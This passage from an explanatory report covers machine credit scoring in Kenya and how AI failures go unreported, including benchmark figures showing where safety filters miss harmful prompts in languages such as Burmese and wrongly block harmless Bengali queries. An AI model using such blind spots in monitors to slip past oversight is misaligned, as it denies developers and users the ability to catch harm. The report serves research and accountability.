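P(default) = σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature, each b is a weight fitted to the past loans, and σ, the function from the Stanford team's formula, turns any number into a probability.

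In an invented scorecard, everyone starts at −1.5. Irregular income adds 0.8, a year of wallet history subtracts 0.6, and an earlier repaid loan subtracts 0.9. A seller with irregular income, a year of history and no earlier loan scores −1.3, a predicted default risk of 21.4%. A clerk with the same history and a steady income scores −2.1, or 10.9%. If the lender accepts risks of up to 13%, the clerk gets a loan and the seller doesn't. One repaid loan would lower the seller's predicted risk to 10.0%, slightly below the clerk's, but she can't repay a loan until someone gives her one.

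The predicted risk usually also determines the size of the loan. Many lenders start with a tiny loan and offer a larger one after each repayment. Every repayment or default then becomes a training example for the next version of the model.

Not all automated lending uses machine learning. M-Shwari, which started digital lending in Kenya in 2012, began with a simple scoring rule based on mobile-money use, according to Björkegren and Grissen. Adding records can matter more than improving the model. The Kenyan bank KCB began counting money that customers receive through M-PESA and PesaLink, a bank transfer service. Pulse Kenya's *New scoring models push KCB mobile loans to Sh1.5B per day* reports that this enlarged the pool of customers with ready-made scores and raised their loan limits. Some of those customers were presumably just as creditworthy before, but the bank wasn't using the records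 that showed it.

### How well phone records predict repayment

Björkegren and Grissen studied phone contracts rather than cash loans. A phone company in a middle-income South American country wanted to move customers from prepaid credit to a monthly bill, which amounts to lending them about 30 dollars a month. Only 34% of adults there had a bank account, but 89% of households had a mobile phone. The data cover 7,068 customers who accepted the offer. Of these, 11% defaulted, meaning they were more than 15 days late with a bill. The researchers tested whether customers' calls and texts from before the switch could have predicted who would default.

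By their most conservative measure, the riskiest fifth of customers defaulted 2.8 times as often as the safest fifth. For customers with a thin financial history, the models built on phone records had an area under the curve of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.94 for the child-welfare model. Models built on credit bureau files scored only 0.51 to 0.57 for the same customers, hardly better than guessing. The phone-record models scored 0.63 to 0.77 for customers with no financial history, whom a bureau can't score.

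The practical gain is smaller than "2.8 times" may make it sound. If the company had used the bureau's ratings to choose the safer half of customers with credit histories, 9.7% of those accepted would have defaulted. With the phone-based score, 8.3% would have, which is 14 fewer defaults per 1,000 accepted customers.

The score is also a poor guide to any one person. If 11% of all customers defaulted, and the middle groups defaulted at least as often as the safest fifth, then at most about 23% of the riskiest fifth defaulted. So at least three out of four people in that fifth paid their bills.

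Results may differ for cash loans, because the phone company could cut off anyone who didn't pay and had picked customers who used their phones a fair amount. Grissen also worked for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a firm that develops credit scores, while the firm collected the data. But the records didn't include airtime purchases or mobile-money payments, which would probably help a lender predict repayment better.

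Models like these can also go out of date. If customers who joined in March happened to have a bad month, a model may keep treating whatever they had in common as a sign of risk after that month has passed. Björkegren and Grissen reduced this problem by comparing people only with others from the same period. Their models still outperformed the credit bureau models when trained on one period and tested on another.

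Some lenders don't have local examples to train on. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes a project by Speakman and colleagues that launched phone-based loans in one East African country using data from another. It also describes a study by Shema of a large phone company in Rwanda, where airtime top-ups alone predicted repayment about as well as much more intrusive data. If that result holds elsewhere, lenders can't easily justify collecting everything on a borrower's phone as necessary for credit scoring.

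### Why a lender doesn't learn from its refusals

Björkegren and Grissen could test their method only because the phone company was unusually permissive, accepting people with good credit bureau records, bad ones and none to find out how risky different customers were. An established lender normally sees repayment only from people its current model approved. Björkegren and Grissen call this the "missing labels" problem, also known as the selective-label problem.

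Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 13%, and its model estimates 30% for market traders when the true figure is 8%. The lender refuses every trader, so none of them can show that the estimate is wrong by repaying, and the data used to train the next model include no loans to traders. If the model instead estimates 8% when the true figure is 30%, the lender approves the traders and loses money within weeks, and the next model will correct the error. Repayment data and the accuracy figures based on them therefore reveal mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. A lender can have an excellent repayment record while turning away thousands of people who would have repaid.

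The remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random, which needn't cost much. If the lender made a hundred loans of 1,000 shillings to the traders, each with a fee of 150 shillings, it would earn 5,800 shillings if 8% defaulted (92 fees minus 8 lost loans) and lose 19,500 shillings, or about 150 dollars, if 30% did. A hundred loans are enough to tell these two rates apart. But at the higher rate, 30 people who would otherwise have had no debt would end up in default.

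Loan ladders also let lenders learn about strangers at little cost, because the first loan is very small. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the Digital Financial Services Association of Kenya, an industry group, writes in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that millions of Kenyans ended up on credit bureau blacklists over mobile loans, many of them for less than 500 shillings (about four dollars). Each of those small defaults gave the lender one training example, but the borrower may have lost access to credit from every lender that consults the bureau.

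### How Nairobi lenders build their models

Mwesigwa and colleagues spent February to November 2025 with data science and product teams at startups, phone companies and banks in Nairobi. They found much more improvisation than the formula suggests, since it makes risk look like something that already exists and only needs to be measured. The teams used technical and legal workarounds to build their datasets, interpreted risk in several ways, and settled whether a model performed well enough by political as well as technical means.

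One cause is probably that a single company holds most of the useful records. Mwesigwa and colleagues say that Safaricom, which runs M-PESA, holds over 95% of Kenya's telecom and financial technology data. A startup without access to those records has to find other evidence of how people handle money.

In their ethnography, Mwesigwa and colleagues use "alignment" in a different sense from AI safety researchers, to mean the work of making a model, a company and the surrounding society fit one another. They argue that teams adjust models to local conditions, but that conditions also change to suit the models. For instance, a seller who hears that regular top-ups raise her limit might start buying airtime every Monday. Her score would improve although her ability to repay had not, and the regularity of top-ups would become less informative about everyone.

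Borrowers also adapt in ways that make repayment records unreliable as training labels. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that some pay off one digital loan by taking out another from a different lender. The first lender records a repayment, raises the borrower's limit and trains its next model on the case as a success, even though the borrower is still in debt.

The ethnography can't show how often any of this happens, and its main findings concern the companies more than the borrowers. It does show that an outside auditor who examined only a lender's final model would miss many of the choices that determine who gets credit.

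### Loans that pay the lender and harm the borrower

Even a model that predicts default accurately can approve loans that harm borrowers, because the lender and the borrower break even at different levels of risk.

Take a loan of 1,000 shillings with a fee of 150. If the borrower repays, the lender earns 150, and if she defaults, it loses 1,000 (ignoring its running costs and anything it recovers later). With a default risk of p, the lender expects a profit when

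150(1 − p) > 1,000p, which means p < 150 ÷ 1,150 = 13.0%

Now suppose that a repaid loan leaves the borrower 100 shillings better off after the fee, for example because she could buy more stock. Defaulting costs her the equivalent of 1,000, even after counting the money she kept. That covers the calls from debt collectors, the trouble with relatives and the loans she can't get later. She can expect to gain when

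100(1 − p) > 1,000p, which means p < 100 ÷ 1,100 = 9.1%

| Default risk | Lender's average result | Borrower's average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +92.5 | +45 |
| 11% | +23.5 | −21 |
| 15% | −22.5 | −65 |

When the risk is between 9.1% and 13.0%, the loan is profitable for the lender but harms the average borrower. The model estimated the risk correctly, and the lender applied a cut-off that maximises its own profit. This is an alignment failure in the broad sense, like the child-welfare score that predicted separation from the family instead of danger.

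A higher fee moves the two limits in opposite directions. If the fee rises to 200, the lender can accept risks of up to 16.7%. The borrower's gain from a repaid loan drops to 50, so she benefits only if the risk is below 4.8%. The range of risks at which loans are harmful grows from about 4 percentage points to 12.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of default. If defaulting costs the borrower only 500, with the original fee, she gains at any default risk below 16.7%. The lender would then refuse loans with a risk between 13.0% and 16.7% that would have helped her. Finding out which case is more common would require measuring how default affects people, which a lender has no business reason to do.

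Better prediction would help both the lender and its borrowers. If it lends to 100 people who each have an 11% risk of default, 11 will default, the lender will make 2,350 shillings, and the borrowers will lose 2,100 between them. If it could identify those 11 in advance and lend only to the other 89, it would make 13,350 and the 89 would gain 8,900 between them. But phone-based scores are far less accurate than that.

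### How much Kenyans borrow

Mutiso writes that Kenya's 256 licensed digital lenders have disbursed 8.37 million loans worth over 150 billion shillings. The loan figures come from a July press release by the Central Bank of Kenya, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), which gives the value as 150.56 billion shillings as of May but the number of lenders as 252. The figure of 252 must be right, because the bank had licensed 29 more by 1 October, bringing the total to 281, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026).

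The loans that the press release describes as "granted" are almost certainly the amount borrowers owed at the time, not the total ever lent. The release put them at 109.8 billion shillings in November 2025, according to Radio Generation's *Central Bank licenses 42 more digital credit providers*. Outstanding loans were 110.1 billion a month later in the central bank's annual supervision report, according to Capital FM's *CBK* (2026). The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) gives 153.8 billion outstanding in June 2026, double the amount a year earlier. Half of that is close to the 76.8 billion that lenders had "disbursed" by June 2025, according to Sacco Review's *Majority of Kenyans borrowing Ksh 1,000 or less default on loans*.

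| Month | KSh billion | Loans (millions) | Described as | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 76.8 | 5.5 (borrowers) | Disbursed | Sacco Review |
| November 2025 | 109.8 | 6.6 | Issued | Radio Generation |
| December 2025 | 110.1 | 6.74 (active accounts) | Outstanding | Capital FM |
| May 2026 | 150.56 | 8.37 | Granted | Central Bank of Kenya |
| June 2026 | 153.8 | not given | Outstanding | The Rio Times |
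| August 2026 | 165.1 | 9.6 | Issued | Capital FM |

The August total is a little under 1.3 billion dollars. Since many loans are short, lenders must lend several times the outstanding amount each year. If the average loan lasted three months, for example, keeping 165 billion shillings on loan would take about 660 billion in new lending every year. The number of scoring decisions is even larger because it includes refusals, and nobody publishes how many there are.

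Some of the growth comes from licensing rather than new lending, because a lender already in business adds its existing loans to the statistics when it gets its licence. The number of licensed lenders rose from 85 at the end of 2023 to 195 two years later.

These figures exclude banks. Amadala (2026) reports that KCB alone lends about 1.5 billion shillings a day by mobile phone, or nearly 550 billion a year. Amadala also cites the central bank as saying that almost eight in ten loans in Kenya are now made through digital channels. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite the World Bank's 2025 survey of financial habits, which found that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers and 25% borrow only that way.

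"No credit officer read 8.37 million applications," Mutiso writes. "Models did." That is probably true of most small loans. But the licensed lenders also finance vehicles and businesses, and staff may well read those applications. Some of the "models" may also be rules as simple as M-Shwari's first one.

The average digital loan was 16,341 shillings in December 2025, up 17.4% in a year, according to Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341*. (Capital FM's coverage of the annual report describes the average as broadly unchanged, but by its own figures the amount outstanding grew by 99.6% and the number of accounts by only 71%, so the average rose.) Business Daily also reports that people increasingly borrow for food and school fees. A loan for stock can pay for itself, as in the worked example, but a loan for food has to be repaid from income that was already too small.

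### How many borrowers default

Published default rates for small Kenyan loans are alarming and easy to misread. Sacco Review, citing the country's Financial Sector Stability Report, says that 83.1% of lending in loans of up to 1,000 shillings was seriously overdue (non-performing) in June 2025, as was 69.4% of lending in loans between 1,000 and 5,000 shillings. The article concludes that eight in ten borrowers of the smallest sums failed to repay.

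A lender's non-performing ratio can be much higher than its default rate, because good loans leave the books within weeks while bad ones stay until they are written off. For example, a lender might make 100 one-month loans every month, of which ten are never repaid, and never write off the bad debt. After two years, its books would contain the current month's 100 loans and 230 bad ones from the previous 23 months. Its non-performing ratio would be about 70%, although only 10% of its borrowers default.

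Real lenders write off some debts, so the true default rate is probably higher than 10%. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite rates as high as 40%. A lender that lost the whole loan each time would then need a fee of 667 shillings on every 1,000 to break even. A fee of 150 for a month already amounts to about 180% a year, so accusations that digital lenders charge more than 100% a year don't imply fees near 667. Either the lenders eventually recover much of the money, or 40% describes an especially bad product or period.

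This uncertainty matters to the borrower as well as the lender. The conclusion of the worked example depends on whether the risk is nearer 5%, 11% or 15%, and the public data aren't enough to determine that for any group of Kenyan borrowers.

### What borrowers gain and lose

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from M-Shwari. Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) compared customers whose credit scores fell just above the lender's cut-off with those just below it. These two groups are nearly alike, so later differences probably come from the loan. According to a summary of the findings by Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, about 34% of eligible customers took a loan, and access made people roughly 6 percentage points less likely to forgo essential expenses after a shock such as an illness.

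This evidence is useful because it concerns borrowers near the cut-off, whose interests are most likely to diverge from the lender's. It suggests that M-Shwari's cut-off wasn't so loose that the typical marginal borrower suffered. But an average can hide the borrowers who lost. In the worked example at 11% risk, 89 out of 100 borrowers come out ahead, and the other 11 each lose ten times as much as any of the 89 gains. A survey of whether people had to cut essential spending could still record an improvement across all 100.

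The loans also added to other credit instead of replacing it, so households became more indebted as well as more resilient.

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial in Nigeria with a digital lender that approved some applicants at random, whatever their credit score. After about three months, those applicants reported noticeably higher well-being than the others. The trial found no significant effect on other measures of welfare, and it ruled out large short-term changes in either direction in income, spending, resilience to shocks and women's economic power. Offering larger loans made no significant difference.

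Random approval avoids the selective-label problem because it includes people the model would have refused. In the trial, small digital loans didn't lift people out of poverty or ruin the average borrower within three months, which counts against the strongest claims on both sides. However, three months is short for someone who rolls one loan into the next, and too short to show how blacklisting affects later borrowing.

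Most of the reported harm in Kenya happens after a loan is approved. Mwesigwa and colleagues list high interest, privacy violations and aggressive debt collection, including public shaming. Business Daily reported in July 2026 that complaints about digital lenders had risen fivefold. Growth in lending probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but more licensed lenders and better-known complaint channels may have contributed. Complaints are bound to cover collection much more than scoring, because a borrower threatened by a debt collector knows whom to complain about, while someone wrongly refused a loan usually has no evidence of the error.

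### Does scoring treat women or rural borrowers worse?

Nobody can answer this question for African digital lenders from public data. Kanziga and colleagues found no public African dataset that adequately records loan defaults together with borrowers' gender, location and education. They instead used survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to predict whether a person has a bank account. They defend account ownership as a proxy for the lender's decision about whom to serve at all, but the proxy is loose because many people without bank accounts repay their loans.

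Their model has two parts. A logistic scorecard produces a probability that a regulator can trace to individual factors, and a more complex machine-learning model then corrects it. For each person, they calculate how much of the result comes from the scorecard:

ρ = p ÷ (p + |c|)

Here p is the scorecard's probability and c is the weighted correction. When ρ is below 0.7, Kanziga and colleagues class the prediction as driven by machine learning, and such predictions are harder to explain to the applicant.

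Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to fall into this opaque group. People with at most a primary education were 32 points more likely to do so than those with a secondary education, and Ugandans were 22 points more likely than Kenyans. Men and women fell into it at practically the same rate. If a real lender's model behaved like this, the applicants with the least schooling would have the hardest time finding out why it had refused them.

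Part of the pattern may come from the formula, however. Suppose the correction is 0.05 for two people. If the scorecard gives the first an 80% chance of having an account, ρ is 0.94 and the prediction counts as fully interpretable. If it gives the second a 10% chance, ρ is 0.67 and the prediction counts as opaque. Rural and less educated people are less likely to have bank accounts, so the formula tends to classify their predictions as opaque. If the model instead predicted the chance of *not* having an account, the second person's chance would be 90% and ρ would be 0.95. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on which outcome counts as positive, and they leave a version on a different scale to later work.

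The study offers some support for simple models. The complete model had an area under the curve of 0.869, and a scorecard alone scored only 0.015 lower. If the difference is as small for real loans, a lender using the scorecard could give every applicant a traceable reason for its decision while losing little accuracy. Other research on ordinary credit data has found larger gains from complex models, of three to five points on a 100-point scale.

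None of this tests for wrongful refusals, because that requires lending to people the lender had planned to refuse. A lender could run such a test and break the results down by gender and district. If Kenyan lenders have done so, they haven't published the results.

### What the law requires

Kenya's central bank began to license digital lenders in 2022 because of complaints about high costs, unethical debt collection and misuse of personal data. It has since received more than 900 applications. The bank checks business models, consumer protection and the fitness of owners and managers, but that list does not include whether a lender's credit scoring is accurate or fair to market traders.

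The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) summarises draft regulations that would replace those of 2022 and extend to all lenders that don't take deposits, digital or not. The draft regulations cover credit appraisal, pricing, complaints, inspections and an enforceable code of conduct, with penalties for breaches. The summary doesn't mention automated decisions. The statement's cost-benefit analysis seems to come from another document, because it says the regulations "will only affect banks" that break banking law, whereas the drafts cover lenders that aren't banks.

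Kanziga and colleagues write that Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and South Africa now all require lenders to document the basis of automated credit decisions, but they don't cite a specific clause. They also conclude that none of the data protection laws in force sets a standard for how explainable a credit decision must be.

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by software that significantly affect them. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, and a lender can probably rely on one of these exceptions. Even then, the lender must tell the applicant in writing that the decision was automated, and the applicant can ask the lender to reconsider it or make a new decision that isn't purely automated. The section doesn't require the lender to explain the score.

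Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 is similar. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

India's 2023 data protection law contains no comparable right, but the Reserve Bank of India regulates what digital lenders may collect and do. Under its 2025 directions, a lender must record a borrower's age, occupation and income before lending, and it can't raise a credit limit unless the borrower explicitly asks. Loan apps may not read contact lists, call logs or media files on the phone, so they can't take from it the kind of call records that Björkegren and Grissen used. This protects borrowers' privacy and shields their relatives from debt collectors, but it may leave some people without a score.

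Enforcement has followed the complaints. In 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner fined the lender Mulla Pride nearly three million shillings for using people's contact details to send threatening messages. Business Daily reported in July 2026 that unlicensed lenders had lost the right to pursue unpaid loans. Both measures address conduct that borrowers can see and can be enforced without inspecting a lender's model.

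Mutiso, who heads the industry's association, wants Kenya to go further within a year. The association asks for a register of the models each lender runs, clear reasons for every automated refusal, a way to correct wrong data and human review on request. He also advises lenders to demand error rates by customer group from the firms that sell them scoring systems. He presents human review as a new rule, but section 35 already lets applicants ask for a decision that isn't purely automated. That may mean that few lenders offer it in practice.

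The industry has its own reasons for wanting regulation. Mutiso admits that high standards protect licensed lenders from competitors, and he wants lighter rules for mature, explainable scorecards. But a lender using an explainable scorecard may still refuse every market trader for having an irregular income.

He also holds up the European Union as a model, wrongly claiming that its rules for credit scoring took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since July had postponed them to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

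## Would anyone notice when a system fails?

Machine translation into Tigrinya, which about nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes these examples from an article in the magazine Rest of World. A patient would probably question the insecticides. But syphilis is a real disease, and a patient who reads no English can't check the translation against the original, so that error may well go unnoticed.

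### From the user to someone who can fix it

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from a harm to a public incident database into six stages. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. Someone must then make a record that survives, and the record must reach a person who reports it. A database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. A developer could fix the fault long before the last stage, but only if the failure gets through the earlier ones.

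Failures are harder to recognise for people who use AI because they have no doctor or lawyer to ask. Some harm also takes months to appear. If a chatbot recommends the wrong fertiliser and the harvest is poor, the farmer may reasonably blame the rain. A pattern of wrongful refusals by a scoring system becomes visible only when someone compares many applicants.

A patient who notices a wrong diagnosis on her discharge note may still blame the nurse. If the note came through a clinic's messaging service, she may not know that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was.

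She then needs somewhere to complain in Tigrinya. A support worker who can't read the complaint might use translation software, and if that software confuses the same two diseases, the English version could hide the error. Ushahidi, a non-profit known for collecting reports from the public, has documented how speakers of low-resource languages are often excluded from decisions about AI development. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026) says this work aims to improve how people report failures and get them corrected.

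Even when a complaint is understood, someone still has to act on it. A developer may have few customers who speak the language and no good data with which to fix the fault. A case reaches court only if a claimant can afford to bring it, and journalists need a story that readers will follow. An auditor may find the problem and still be unable to publish it, as happened with the South American child-welfare model.

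Few regulators receive reports of AI failures automatically. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. The two American laws apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. The European law is broader, but it doesn't require authorities to pool or publish the reports. None of these laws would bring a wrongly refused loan in Nairobi to a regulator's attention, although a Kenyan borrower can still complain under ordinary data protection law.

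### How companies monitor use

Developers can't read every conversation, so they rely first on automated filters, which can block a message or mark it for human review. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) infers from earlier research that ChatGPT's website checks both prompts and answers with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a publicly available filter. OpenAI's filter covers categories such as violence, hate and self-harm, so it is unlikely to flag a discharge note that names the wrong disease.

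A second method summarises conversations without showing staff the originals. Anthropic described its system, Clio, in 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic reported that Clio found harmful conversations its filters had missed, including some in which users asked for a translation.

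The minimum size protects privacy, but it could hide failures in languages with few users. Suppose staff see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, and 300 Tigrinya speakers get mistranslated medical notes. Their conversations would probably end up in a larger group about translating medical documents, most of which the model translated correctly.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on accounts they have banned for abuses such as fraud, hacking and covert propaganda. These reports cover users who meant harm and aren't designed to catch bad answers to questions asked in good faith.

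Companies depend largely on user feedback, such as the thumbs-down button under an answer, to learn when a system fails. But ratings measure whether users are satisfied, so they work best for failures that users can already see. A user who believes a wrong answer may be satisfied with it.

Developers publish little about how well their moderation filters and complaint systems work in particular languages. When OpenAI released a new version of its moderation filter in 2024, it reported an average improvement of 42% across 40 languages, with more than fivefold gains in Telugu and Bengali. A fivefold gain on a very low score can still leave a low score, so these figures don't show how much harmful material the filter catches. No major developer seems to publish how many complaints it receives or resolves in each language.

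### How well filters work outside English

Independent tests fill part of this gap. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. In the general part of the test, they took 600 prompts from existing English benchmarks, and people fluent in both languages corrected the machine translations. They report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags):

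F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They also give the share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of 251 harmless and 349 harmful prompts, so one can calculate how many harmful prompts each filter caught.

| Filter | Harmful caught: English | Harmful caught: Burmese | False alarms: English | False alarms: Burmese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
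| OpenAI Moderation | 54% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 42% | 12% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Google Model Armor | 50% | 25% | 16.3% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79% | 57% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 70% | 63% | 12.4% | 17.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 91% | 80% | 34.7% | 28.7% |

OpenAI's filter flagged nothing in Burmese, while it caught about 40% of harmful prompts in Indonesian and 12% in Tamil.

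A zero like this could mean that the cut-off is too high, but a lower one wouldn't help OpenAI's filter in Burmese. Filters usually calculate a score and block anything above a set level, often 0.5, and Tasawong and colleagues found that two of the filters did best at around 0.1. They also used a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores would get about 58%, the share of prompts that are harmful, and OpenAI's filter got 58.3%. ShieldGemma 2B, a small filter from Google, caught only about 4% of the harmful Burmese prompts but scored 74% on this measure, so it could partly distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a lower cut-off would help.

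The researchers instructed GPT-OSS 20B, which isn't a dedicated filter, to act as one. Its performance dropped much less from English to Burmese than that of most of the commercial products, but it flagged about a third of the harmless English prompts. A service that blocked that many ordinary questions would soon lose its users, though one that only marked them for review might accept the extra work.

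In the same benchmark, when a harmless prompt received a harmful answer, Llama Guard 3 8B misclassified the pair more than 99% of the time, often by passing both. Filters seem to rely heavily on the prompt, which helps against malicious users but does little to protect someone who asks in good faith.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models, eight of them dedicated filters, could recognise when a conversation in African languages broke a rule for how an assistant should behave. GPT-5 wrote the rules from questions by 155 experts in six countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. Other models then wrote conversations that kept or broke those rules, and Google Translate translated everything into ten languages.

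The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter that can apply whatever rules it is given, had an F1 score of 95 when the rules and conversations were in English and 52 when both were in an African language. Llama Guard 3's score fell from 50 to 38, while that of PolyGuard, a multilingual filter, rose from 58 to 61. Llama Guard and PolyGuard may have scored low in English partly because they use their own fixed categories of harm and don't apply new rules.

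Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in the African language. Gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, scored 81 instead of 52. A local service could make this change at no cost. The improvement also suggests that part of the drop came from the translated rules, whose quality varied widely before Abdullahi and colleagues removed the worst.

Errors were most common in Nyanja, where the models misclassified 44% of fully translated conversations, and least common in Swahili, at 24%. Guessing would misclassify about 50% if violations made up half the test. But removing bad translations left only 39 test items in Nyanja, compared with 435 in Swahili, and native speakers had checked samples in just four of the languages.

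Scarce training text doesn't explain every gap. Mustafa and Wu cite tests from Singapore in which Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 score of 66.5 on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 0.06 on Chinese. Chinese text is abundant online, so a more likely explanation is that the product, as tested, wasn't set up for Chinese.

Filters can also block harmless queries. One kind blocks text that a model finds statistically surprising, on the theory that attacks look odd. Mustafa and Wu report that such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. A company that counted blocked messages as attacks would wrongly record a large amount of abuse from Bengali speakers.

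Developers can narrow the gap if they train for it. For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated about 870,000 training examples in each of eight languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including English. The largest resulting filter's scores varied by less than one point across the region's languages. The team designed both the filter and the main benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing. Native speakers also judged about 8% of a sample of the training data to be poor, mostly in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched to Thai or English.

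### Where the developer can't look

All of this monitoring requires the conversation to pass through a system the developer can inspect. When a farming charity builds an advice service on a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company processes the messages, but the contract may restrict what that company can store or read. The company sees the charity's account rather than the individual farmers, and it never learns what happened to the crop.

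The charity is better placed in some ways, because its staff know the farmers and speak their language. But it would need to keep logs, have someone read them, and be able to tell model faults from faults in its own documents. The farming service that Eticas assessed in Kenya and Bihar had worked hard on accuracy but had no plan for AI-specific incidents.

Open-weight models run on other people's machines, so the developer sees no conversations unless someone chooses to send them. This is an advantage for a clinic that wants to keep patient records private, but the developer also can't correct a fault everywhere at once. Even after it publishes a better version, the old copies keep running until each clinic or firm replaces them.

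### What incident databases collect

Outsiders who want to know how often AI fails usually turn to public databases of incidents. In the AI Incident Database, volunteers submit news articles and other documents, and human editors decide what qualifies. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated. Language models classify each group of related articles from a news service as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither.

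When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the first had 1,460 incidents, and the second had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The counts differ largely because the two collect cases differently. The OECD monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it can count a story that returns to the news a month later as a new incident.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined where such records come from, using data up to May 2024. The eight outlets that supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database were all American or British, led by The Guardian with 143. Seven submitters, counting all anonymous submissions as one, accounted for about 70% of its incidents. In a third database, AIAAIC, 424 of 905 incidents (46.9%) listed the United States as the only country, compared with 21 for India. Per person, the US count is more than 80 times India's.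 The gap partly reflects where technology companies are based, because AIAAIC's country field can refer to where an incident originated as well as where it had effects.

Later studies find a skew in the same direction. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that reports in the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media. One prolific contributor described searching for articles about an incident until they contained nothing new or time ran out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations.

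*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from all three databases. It notes that their sources are mostly English and that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that someone can report. It does not code incidents by country, so it does not update the 2024 figure. Some volunteers now use translation software to look for cases in other languages, which may have reduced the imbalance since then.

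News coverage is uneven even for highly visible events. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding by Eisensee and Strömberg that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. AI failures such as a refused loan or a mistranslated note are far less visible than disasters.

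### Why a short record can hide many failures

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × failures per use × chance that a failure enters the record

A low total number of reports can therefore mean that a system is safe, that few people use it, or that failures in that place rarely get reported. Underreporting can easily outweigh the other two factors, because reports can be lost at each of several stages and these losses multiply. The table gives made-up probabilities for two kinds of failure.

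| Chance at each stage | Chatbot user in the United States | Loan applicant in a low-resource-language region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person notices | 50% | 20% |
| Someone traces it to the AI system | 60% | 20% |
| Someone reports it and is understood | 20% | 5% |
| The press covers it | 5% | 2% |
| A database includes it | 50% | 10% |
| Failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected entries | 15 | 0.4 |

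The second group has ten times as many failures but most likely no entries in the record. The two groups differ by at most a factor of five at any single stage, yet a failure in the first group is 375 times as likely to be recorded.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately and following changes over time. If the chance that harm is recorded stays about the same from year to year, it cancels out, and a faster rise in harm than in use suggests that the system is becoming more dangerous. This method doesn't work for comparing countries where that chance differs. It also fails if reporting improves, since a new technology desk at a Nairobi newspaper could make Kenyan failures appear to rise suddenly.

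Their example shows how much one disclosure can matter. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it. The matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the number of cases they covered rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of that increase probably comes from three stories that each covered many cases, one of them based on OpenAI's figures about its users.

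Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100. That is probably the right choice for now for wrongful loan refusals in most countries.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The best-documented case of a technology company noticing a failure too late involves Facebook's ranking system, an older kind of AI. The system chose which posts each user saw, partly by predicting which ones would attract likes, comments and shares, and it used this engagement as a proxy for what people valued. A post calling for violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, could draw hundreds of comments, and the system counted angry comments as engagement too.

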